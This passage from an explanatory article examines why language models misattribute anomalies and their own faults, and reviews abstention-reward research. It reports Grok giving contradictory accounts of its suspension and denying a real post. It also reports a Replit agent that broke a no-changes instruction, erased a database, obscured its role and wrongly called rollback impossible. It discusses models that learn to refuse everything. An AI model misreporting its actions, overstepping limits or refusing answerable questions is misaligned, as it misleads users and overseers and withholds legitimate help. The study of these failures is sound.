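or 26 out of 100. The eight models in the study averaged only 10 to 17 for their top answers about Google's incidents. Yet none of the eight matching words identifies the cause. "Service" matches only because it appears in both the load balancer's name and the phrase "backend service". By the same formula, "Someone changed a traffic routing setting and broke attachments" would score only about 6, although it is much closer to the truth.

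Tran and colleagues point out that published causes often have the form "A due to B", where A is the symptom and B the cause. A model can copy A from the summary and score well without identifying B. BERTScore, which compares meaning instead of exact words, has a similar weakness. Every model's top answers averaged between 77 and 82 for every company's incidents, even though about three quarters of the answers the researchers checked by hand were wrong.

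### Grok's explanations of its own suspension

A chatbot can give contradictory explanations of its own faults, though users may expect it to explain these more reliably than faults in a stranger's server. On 11 August 2025, X suspended Grok's account for less than half an hour, and users asked Grok why. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Can't Control His AI* (2025) describes three incompatible answers. One gave the cause as "inappropriate posts", and another gave it as Grok's statements about genocide in Gaza. The third was that no suspension had happened and that the reports were "likely misinformation".

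Grok gave other versions too. NDTV's *Elon Musk's Grok Account Briefly Suspended On X?* quotes a reply in which Grok called a screenshot of the suspension fake. According to BOOM's *Grok Pulled Offline, Then Reappears*, Grok told French speakers that it had quoted American homicide statistics by race, and told Portuguese speakers that the cause might have been "bugs or mass reports".

The Hill reported that Elon Musk, who owns X, called the suspension "just a dumb error" and said Grok didn't know the reason. Musk had an interest in playing down the incident and did not specify the error, so his statement is weak evidence of the cause. If he is right, the Portuguese answer came closest, and it was also less definite than most of the others. PC Gamer's *AI chatbot once again transforms from super genius into stupid tool* argues that Grok was repeating the kind of reason people usually give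 for a suspension.

Grok couldn't have determined through introspection why X suspended its account. The suspension didn't change the model's parameters, and the reason would be available to the model only if someone put it in the context. Grok answers questions in threads on X, so its context could also have included users' theories about the suspension.

### What a model can see of its own situation

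Some causes of a chatbot's odd behaviour are visible to the model, at least in part:

| Possible cause | What the model can see |
|---|---|
| An instruction in its system prompt | The current wording, but usually not the earlier wording or who changed it |
| A command the model ran | The command, as long as the record is still in the context |
| Something the model wrote in another conversation | Nothing, unless somebody supplies it |
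| A suspended account, a failed server or a software update | Nothing, unless a message, log or tool reports it |
| A change to the model's parameters | Nothing directly, though the context could include a notice about it |

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about unrelated subjects, such as a baseball player's salary. According to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, Grok told the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci that somebody had changed its prompt and gave her the supposed new text. Grok's developer, xAI, then announced that an "unauthorized modification" had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

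Grok's explanation therefore identified the right kind of cause, a changed prompt. Grok may have taken this from the prompt itself, but it could also have repeated the leading theory among outsiders. In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, the AI researcher Matthew Guzdial suspected the prompt because it is hard to change a model's views quickly in any other way. xAI's announcement did not confirm the wording Grok had supplied, and even an exact copy of the prompt would not have shown who changed it or why.

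Users had answered a similar question that February by reading the prompt, which xAI had left visible. They found an added instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin of xAI confirmed that an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and xAI reversed it (Fortune, 2025).

Reading a model's instructions may not reveal which one caused a fault. In July 2025, a software update reactivated some of Grok's old instructions, and Grok then praised Adolf Hitler. According to the company's statement in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior' and blames 'MechaHitler'*, engineers found the responsible wording through experiments that included ablations, which remove part of a system to see whether its behaviour changes. One cause was an instruction to "follow the tone and context" of the user, according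 to the part of the statement quoted in Willison (2025).

Such experiments compare cases with and without the suspected cause, as Lipton's account requires. A model answering a user normally sees only one version of its prompt, so it can't make this comparison unless somebody gives it a way to run the experiments.

#### The company's statements and the model's guesses

xAI posted its July explanation from the account that Grok also uses to answer people. Readers can therefore mistake the model's guesses for the company's findings. In August 2026, some users received strings of unrelated words from Grok, and the account called this a "rare temporary generation glitch". The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) presents this as a company statement, while Gizmodo's *Grok Is Having a Hard Time* treats it as a chatbot's explanation of itself and gives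 it no weight.

Calling gibberish a glitch explains very little. The reply's more specific claims were doubtful. It advised users to start a fresh chat or regenerate the answer, but some still got gibberish after refreshing the page. It also cited an official status page that showed no incidents, but that page evidently missed some faults, so a model that relied on it could wrongly conclude that nothing had happened.

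Grok has also been wrong about its own posts. In July 2025, it told users that a screenshot of one of its replies was fake because it doesn't "respond in first person as Elon". It used its normal behaviour as evidence that it hadn't written an unusual reply. The journalist Kat Tenbarge had a screen recording that showed the reply was real (*Now Grok is lying about its own posts*, Spitfire News).

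A model's claim that its company is fixing a fault is also unreliable. In January 2026, news outlets reported that Grok had admitted "lapses" that led it to make sexualised deepfakes, and that it was fixing them. Five days later, according to Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026), Grok was still producing such images and there was no evidence that xAI was changing anything.

### When the model caused the fault

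A model that works inside a computer system may have better evidence about a fault, because the model may have caused it. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin was building a project with Replit's AI agent when it ran a command that erased the project's database. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025), the agent first reported that the database appeared empty and that "something happened" to clear it. It later reported that it had broken an instruction to make no more changes without permission.

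A record of the agent's commands would have been enough to identify this cause. The agent may not have had that record in its context when it gave its first answer, but it could have looked for one before suggesting an unknown event.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier saved state, could not recover the data. Lemkin later found that the rollback worked. Hackaday's article nevertheless states that Replit had no rollback features. The agent's commands could show what it had deleted, but not which copies Replit had kept. The agent's claim about recovery could have done more harm than its first explanation, because Lemkin might have believed it and given up on the data.

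OpenAI has tested a method that could help in such cases. It trained a model to write a "confession" about how it carried out a task, and the model admits bad behaviour most of the time, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. An honest confession from Replit's agent would have mentioned the command that erased the data. Confessions would not have helped Grok explain its suspension, because X made that decision and it was not part of a task Grok had carried out.

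Faults inside the model are harder for it to report. In 2024, Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a version of its chatbot in which researchers had amplified the internal features that represent the Golden Gate Bridge. According to Anthropic's description, quoted in Platformer, the model would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll if asked how to spend $10, and would probably describe the bridge if asked what it imagined it looked like.

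Nothing in the context would explain this behaviour, and the change affected both the model's description of itself and its other answers. A model with an internal fault may have the same problem, because it has to use the faulty system to explain the fault. This single example does not test what models can report about their internal states, but it shows that a confident self-description can be a symptom of the fault.

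### Where the missing evidence is

An engineer can often improve a model's diagnosis of a cloud failure by supplying more evidence. For the failure in Google's file uploads, a list of recent configuration changes would probably have helped much more than a longer description of the symptoms. A user asking a chatbot about its own fault usually can't supply such evidence, because only the company has the records.

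If a company's chatbot depends on another company's computers, its own records may show that the service failed but not why, and it may need to ask the other company. In September 2026, SpaceXAI, which now runs Grok, apologised for an outage that affected Grok and other "compute partners". Bell (2026), in *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'*, notes that several AI companies had problems at around the same time.

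Companies could put service notices and a history of prompt changes in a model's context, as Anthropic did when it told Claude Opus 5 about the suspension of Fable 5. But a notice may leave out part of the cause. xAI's statement about the May incident didn't name the person who had changed the prompt, so even a model with the full statement couldn't have identified them.

Without such a notice, Grok could have told users in August 2025 that it had no access to X's decisions about accounts, that both rule violations and mistakes can lead to suspensions, and that X would know which had happened. Grok could not have identified even the kind of cause, because a suspended account looks the same to users whether somebody enforced a rule or made a mistake.

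## Training models to say the cause is outside their knowledge

After X suspended Grok's account, Grok offered several causes instead of saying that it didn't know why. Ordinary training encourages this, because most tests of language models score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer.

### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students sitting an exam with no penalty for mistakes. They asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong because the birthday is in autumn.

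Such errors start when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't read. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" proves that, for facts like these, the share a newly trained base model gets wrong should be at least about as large as the share that appears exactly once in its training data. If 20 per cent of the birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20 per cent wrong. The name of a fire that started after the training cutoff is a similar fact, except that it doesn't appear in the data at all.

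A model could avoid these errors by admitting that it doesn't know, and later training could teach it to. But of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". On these benchmarks, a guess with any chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented details.

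Companies often use the same scoring in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Adding web search doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because guessing still raises the model's expected score whenever the search fails.

This scoring also encourages unnecessary detail. Kalai and colleagues point out that a bluffing student writes "September 30" rather than "Sometime in autumn". If the mark scheme accepts only a date, the vaguer answer earns nothing even when it is true.

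### When an answer is worth the risk

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, propose a different reward, which they call Reinforced Hesitation. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ, a penalty that the developer chooses. An answer with a probability p of being right then earns, on average,

p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−λ) = p − λ(1 − p)

Answering is better than "I don't know" when this is greater than zero, which means that p(1 + λ) > λ, or

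p > λ ÷ (1 + λ)

With no penalty for mistakes, any guess is worthwhile. With a penalty of 1 point, the model should answer only if it is more than 50 per cent sure, and with a penalty of 9, only if it is more than 90 per cent sure. Kalai and colleagues recommend that a test choose the confidence threshold t first, state it in the instructions, and deduct the corresponding penalty of t ÷ (1 − t) points for each mistake.

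We can apply the rule to the orange sky by scoring the kind of cause and the particular cause separately. Suppose smoke has a probability of 87 per cent, as in the earlier example, and the model's best guess at which fire produced it has a 5 per cent chance of being right.

| Reply | Average score with no penalty | Average score with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A low sun | 0.04 | −0.92 |
| I don't know | 0 | 0 |
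| Smoke, from a fire I can't identify | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Smoke, from a fire that the model names | 0.92 | −0.16 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, naming a fire raises the average score by 0.05, so bluffing scores best. With a penalty of 1, naming a fire lowers the average score by 0.90, and the best reply gives the kind of cause without naming a specific one.

The exact penalty doesn't matter much here, because any value between about 0.05 and 6.7 makes it worth mentioning smoke but not naming a fire. With a penalty of 9, the model wouldn't mention smoke either, because an 87 per cent chance of being right is below the 90 per cent threshold. If the catch-all hypothesis had a high enough likelihood to lower the probability of smoke to 49 per cent, even a penalty of 1 would favour "I don't know".

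Neither paper uses a two-part score like this one. Mohamadi and colleagues compare a single final answer with the correct one, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that sorting replies into correct, incorrect and "I don't know" is too crude. A developer would have to decide in advance that "smoke" deserves credit on its own.

The rule also works only if the model's confidence is reasonable. If a model fails to account for the word "noon" and assigns a 95 per cent probability to a low sun, its expected score for giving that explanation is 0.90. The penalty can correct this overconfidence only if the training questions include anomalies for which the typical explanation loses points.

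#### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A model could in principle follow the rule without new training if the prompt stated the penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tested this on 11 frontier models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2, using questions from school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science. The models were allowed to decline to answer, and the prompts set a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer.

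The models typically declined to answer less than 1 per cent of the questions while getting more than 10 per cent wrong, and raising the penalty for wrong answers made almost no difference. A model that answers everything with a 10 per cent error rate scores worse than one that answers nothing once the penalty exceeds 9, so the two largest penalties should have changed the models' behaviour considerably.

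Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. That may be too strong, since other researchers have found that a prompt listing situations in which to decline helps. Recognising a described situation may be easier for a model than using a number of points to decide whether to answer.

### How often models decline when they should

The researchers who tested that kind of prompt were Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly, and they ran it on 20 models from 2024 and early 2025. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model:

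| Type of question | Example | Share that the model declined |
|---|---|---|
| Stale: the answer has changed since training | The current audience score of a television series | 95% |
| Unclear intent | When "we" last missed a basketball tournament, with no team named | 82% |
| Unknown to anybody | Which country will host the 2050 Olympics | 79% |
| Subjective | Who the most innovative living inventor is | 73% |
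| Missing information | How much medicine to give a dog of unstated weight | 69% |
| False premise | When a series is coming to Netflix, if it isn't | 53% |

The 95 per cent for stale questions may overstate how well a model would handle questions about events after its training cutoff. Such events also make a model's knowledge stale, but the stale questions often contain words such as "current" or "most recent", which "Why is the sky orange?" does not. The scoring was also lenient. Another copy of Llama judged the replies and was told to count an approximate answer with a note about the training cutoff as declining. A model that attributed an orange sky at noon to a sunset and added that its knowledge might be out of date could have passed.

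Anomalies with private causes are closer to the questions with missing information. A student's phone readings don't contain the reason for a bad night, just as the question about the dog doesn't contain its weight. Models did less well on questions of this kind, and size didn't help. Averaged over all the datasets, the 8, 70 and 405 billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1 declined 66, 64 and 68 per cent of the questions they should have declined.

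#### The effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary chat models that developers had built them from. Accuracy rose slightly, but the models declined far fewer of the unanswerable questions:

| Model | Answerable questions right | Unanswerable questions declined |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
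| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

The drop averaged 24 percentage points and also occurred in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training focuses on. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer, sometimes after inventing the missing information.

A reward for right answers can't be the whole explanation. DeepSeek made its version of Llama by distillation, which trains one model on another model's output. Kirichenko and colleagues also compared the open Tülu models at each stage of training. The final stage, which rewarded right answers, reduced the share of questions the models declined by only one or two percentage points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 declined 66 per cent, about as many as the ordinary chat models, so a reasoning model doesn't have to be bad at declining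 questions.

### Training with a penalty

Mohamadi and colleagues tested their reward on Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which. They trained the same small model, Qwen3-1.7B, with six penalties. With no penalty, it almost never declined to answer and got about 15 per cent of the puzzles wrong. With a penalty of 1, it declined about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easy ones, and its error rate fell below 2 per cent.

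With a penalty of 10, the model was declining 97 per cent of the easy puzzles after 80 training steps. By step 300 it declined only 10 per cent of them but still declined more than 95 per cent of the hard ones, so it had learned to tell the two apart. With a penalty of 20, it started declining every puzzle and never stopped.

A larger model trained on difficult competition mathematics gave fewer wrong answers as the penalty rose, but it also solved fewer problems. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent, and the model still solved 87.6 per cent of the problems, about one percentage point fewer than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75 per cent, but the model then solved only about 63 per cent of the problems.

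In the same study, giving the model the same puzzle again each time it said "I don't know" raised its accuracy from 77.5 to 92.5 per cent, because a fresh attempt sometimes took a better route. But for a fire the model has never read about, asking again would only give it another chance to make up a name, so a search would be a better next step.

#### When caution takes over

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why training of this kind can produce a model that declines everything. The reward is 1 for success, 0 for an error and c for a safe fallback, such as declining to answer or undoing a change to a database. Falling back is better than trying when the chance of success is below c, so c is the confidence threshold. A c of 0.5 sets the same threshold as a penalty of 1, and a c of 0.8 the same as a penalty of 4.

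In a maze with a hard-to-reach goal and an easy-to-reach safe square, a program trained with standard methods soon went to the safe square every time. This happened at every tested value of c from 0.3 upwards. Similarly, a small language model trained on mathematics with c at 0.4 learned to decline every question in its training set.

The cause is the way that reinforcement learning updates a model. It adjusts the model according to the outcomes of its own attempts. If the model falls back 99 per cent of the time, the training process sees hardly any successes to reinforce, and the adjustments shrink towards zero. Arora and colleagues therefore replaced the average reward with

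(1 − c) × log(probability of success) + c × log(1 − probability of error)

The logarithm falls steeply as a number approaches zero, so a success that has become rare has a large effect on training. The small model that had collapsed under standard training kept improving under this method, called GracefulRL. It finished with 21 per cent of its answers right and declined 58 per cent of the questions.

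A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was trained to follow instructions about how cautious to be. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, it got 79.1 per cent of its answers wrong when told to always answer. When told to be careful and avoid guessing, it got 8.9 per cent wrong, and its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. It must have declined to answer at least 73 per cent of the questions, nearly all of which it would otherwise have got wrong.

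The new formula, which uses logarithms, still allows some guessing. Suppose a model has a 5 per cent chance of naming the right fire whenever it tries, and c is 0.5. The average reward is highest if the model never tries, but a short calculation shows that the new formula gives its highest value if the model tries about 53 per cent of the time. However, training uses 32 sampled attempts at each question, and if none of them succeeds, only the part of the formula that discourages errors has any effect. This would usually happen for a fire missing from the training data, so the model should still learn to decline.

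Mohamadi and colleagues used a standard method, and their models collapsed only at the highest penalty, probably because they could already solve many of the problems. In the maze, collapse happened when the reward for falling back was well above the program's success rate. In training on anomalies, a model that seldom names the right fire could likewise learn to call every fire unknown, including famous ones in its training data.

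### Rewarding stated confidence

Another approach, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), asks the model for an answer together with a confidence q between 0 and 1. The description by Arora and colleagues gives the reward as

1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer, and −q² for a wrong one

If an answer has a probability p of being right, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p. The average is then p², which is about 0.76 for the answer "smoke", with an 87 per cent chance of being right, and 0.0025 for a named fire, with a 5 per cent chance.

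The second figure is tiny but above zero, so the model would do best to name a fire and add that it is 5 per cent confident. A developer can hide answers with a confidence below a set threshold. Otherwise the user sees the name of a fire, possibly an invented one, and may remember the name better than the confidence level.

Arora and colleagues found that GracefulRL gave more right answers and fewer wrong ones than RLCR with such a threshold. During training, the RLCR model's stated confidence kept getting more accurate after its answers had started to get worse. A smaller version learned to use only three confidence levels, 0, 0.1 and 0.2. Mohamadi and colleagues also report that their method does better than a similar one whenever errors carry a penalty. Both comparisons come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they are weaker evidence than an independent test.

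### Doubts that arrive too late

Models that express doubt in their reasoning and then answer confidently seem to have the information they need to decline. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) looked for that information inside ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The tests used questions with no known answer, passages that didn't contain the answer, and questions with a supporting document removed.

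For each question, before the model had written a word, the researchers compared its strongest tendency to begin a normal answer with its strongest tendency to begin a reply such as "I don't know". The comparison matched what the model then did in 97.6 per cent of cases. The results also tended to differ between answerable and unanswerable questions, so the models did distinguish between the two. Even so, the models leaned towards answering 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions.

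The researchers then looked for the parts of each model that determined whether it answered or declined, by learning which parts they could turn down without changing the outcome. Typically about 5 per cent mattered. The parts that promoted answering were concentrated in earlier layers, while those that promoted declining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the decision. Strengthening the later parts reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent but raised needless refusals from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent.

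Reading the activity of these parts without changing them worked better. The researchers trained a small separate program to decide from that activity whether the model should answer. It made the right decision 81.4 per cent of the time, 12.2 percentage points above the model's own initial tendency, and cut needless refusals to 12.7 per cent. It also improved decisions on two datasets not used in its training.

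This method doesn't retrain the model, but it does need access to the model's internal activity, which companies don't usually give to outsiders. It also only decides whether to answer, and does so before the first word, so it can't make a model answer one part of the question about the orange sky and decline another. The study also left out wrong answers to answerable questions, so it doesn't show whether similar signs of uncertainty appear in a model's internal activity when it attributes the color to a low sun.

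### Conflicting knowledge and missing knowledge

A model may have reason to decline to answer because its sources disagree or because it has no sources. The user needs to know which, since only the second problem calls for newer information. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell the two apart by prompting alone.

The example question is "Who is the bell ringer of Notre Dame?". GPT-4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 all answered Quasimodo, a character in a novel. In this method, the model first proposes several angles on the question, such as history and literature, and a second copy removes unsuitable ones. The model then answers several times from each angle, and each answer is weighted by the estimated reliability of its angle. If the answers differ widely in meaning, the model declines to answer and explains the conflict. If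 they cluster around "I don't know", the model answers that it doesn't know. Otherwise, it combines them into a single answer.

This could help with an orange sky, because a question about air pollution might bring up smoke when one about astronomy brings up only sunsets. But the method would probably fail when the model doesn't know about the fire. A model that invents a different fire each time would appear to have conflicting knowledge when it has none. And if every question led to a low sun, the method would rate that answer as reliable because the responses agreed. Both problems arise because the method measures knowledge by comparing the model's answers with each other, which can't reveal a cause that none of them contains.

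### What caution costs

Training a model to decline can make it decline too often. In the Tülu models, the later training that usually improved abstention also led the small version to decline more answerable questions about changing facts. Citing other researchers, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that too large a reward for refusing can make a model refuse indiscriminately. They add that few benchmarks reward abstention, so a model may learn patterns specific to those few and do badly elsewhere. They did not measure either effect themselves.

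Training a model to say that the cause is unknown can lead to needless refusals that outnumber the mistakes it prevents, because most questions are about ordinary events. Suppose that of 1,000 questions about orange skies, 950 concern sunrise or sunset and 50 concern smoke. If training fixes 40 of the 50 wrong answers about smoke but makes the model call the cause unknown in 10 per cent of the ordinary cases, 95 people lose a correct answer in exchange for the 40 corrections. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does, since a wrong explanation of smoke could affect someone's safety, while failing to explain a sunset is only annoying.

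Blanket disclaimers are harder to measure. A model that ends every reply with "the cause may lie after my training cutoff" would do well with a judge like AbstentionBench's, even though users couldn't use the disclaimer to decide which replies to doubt. None of the rewards above discourages this, because a correct answer earns the same reward with or without the disclaimer.

The evidence on transfer to new kinds of question is mixed. In one model, caution learned from mathematics carried over to medicine, history and other subjects, but the effect varied a good deal between datasets. Arora and colleagues trained the model only on mathematics, then tested it on AbstentionBench, which gives a score from 0 to 1 that counts both missed and needless refusals. The model's score rose from 0.47 at a low level of caution to 0.68 at the highest. A comparable chat model from the same family scored 0.59.

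Xu and colleagues avoid retraining by setting a threshold on the model's uncertainty after training. They run the model on questions with known answers, record its uncertainty about each, and choose a threshold that lets it answer a given share of them. The method guarantees a minimum probability that an answer it lets through is right. In tests on six datasets, 75 per cent of these answers were right on average. Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, apply a related idea to written reasoning. They count phrases such as "impossible to determine" and stop the model when it uses them much more often than on answerable questions.

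Both guarantees hold only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the threshold, and questions about anomalies may not. A model may also give the typical explanation without showing uncertainty or writing any of the phrases, in which case neither method would stop it.

### A training and test set for anomalies

None of these papers trains a model to explain anomalies. Their training questions are mainly puzzles, mathematics, medical questions and reading exercises, which usually have a single correct answer. The following untested sketch illustrates what a training set for explaining anomalies might look like.

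The reports would come in matched groups, with as few differences in wording as possible. For a model whose training data ends in June 2020, one group might be:

| Report | Good reply |
|---|---|
| Normal: an orange sky over San Francisco at 7.20 on a September evening | A low sun, with no warning about the training cutoff |
| Anomalous, with a cause after the cutoff: an orange sky there at noon on 9 September 2020 | Smoke, probably from a wildfire that the model can't identify |
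| Anomalous, with a cause before the cutoff: thick smoke over the Bay Area in November 2018 | Smoke from the fire that destroyed much of Paradise, with its name |
| False: an orange sky over the whole city at noon on a day in 2012 when weather records show a clear sky | The model knows of no such event and would expect to, so the date may be wrong |

The matching keeps the model from learning to say "unknown" whenever someone mentions the sky, which it could do if every question about a strange sky had an unknown cause. The 2018 case also protects against the collapse that Arora and colleagues found, because it rewards the model for naming a specific cause it knows. The false reports have to concern events the model would have heard of if they had happened, since it has no basis for rejecting an invented report about last week.

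Other groups could use file dates, bills, deliveries and failed servers. The server failures could come from CloudIR-Bench, which pairs incident summaries with published causes. Whenever the company moved the training cutoff past a group's anomaly, that group would need a new one.

The test would measure three kinds of error: giving the typical explanation for an anomaly, calling the cause of a normal event unknown, and accepting a false report. It needs all three because a model can avoid any one of them with a simple habit:

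| Habit | Anomalies given the typical explanation | Normal events called unknown | False reports accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the typical explanation | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Always say that the cause is unknown | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Always deny that the event happened | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model that denied everything would get a perfect score on all three measures, so the test would also have to count the true reports that the model rejected. It should count invented details separately, since a model that gave a made-up "Cedar Ridge Fire" as the cause would still have avoided the typical explanation.

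The training reward could use the two-part score from the orange sky example, with a penalty of about 1 for each mistake. A small deduction whenever the model warns about its cutoff on a normal event would discourage blanket disclaimers. If half the training reports were anomalies, the model might learn to predict them far too often, so the developer would need to test it on a sample where anomalies are as rare as in real user reports.

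The developer should not train the model to repeat the true names of the fires. Kalai and colleagues cite a study in which training on new facts reduced false answers at first and increased them later. A model that practised giving names it had no basis for could learn to do the same for other events. With the reward described here, guessed names would nearly always lose points, so the model would learn to leave them out.

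Finally, the developer should keep some subjects out of training and use them for testing. For example, the developer could train a model on questions about skies and servers, then test it on questions about bills and deliveries. If the model still gave the typical explanation for an odd bill, the training would have taught it about skies and servers without teaching it to check a usual cause against what the user reported.
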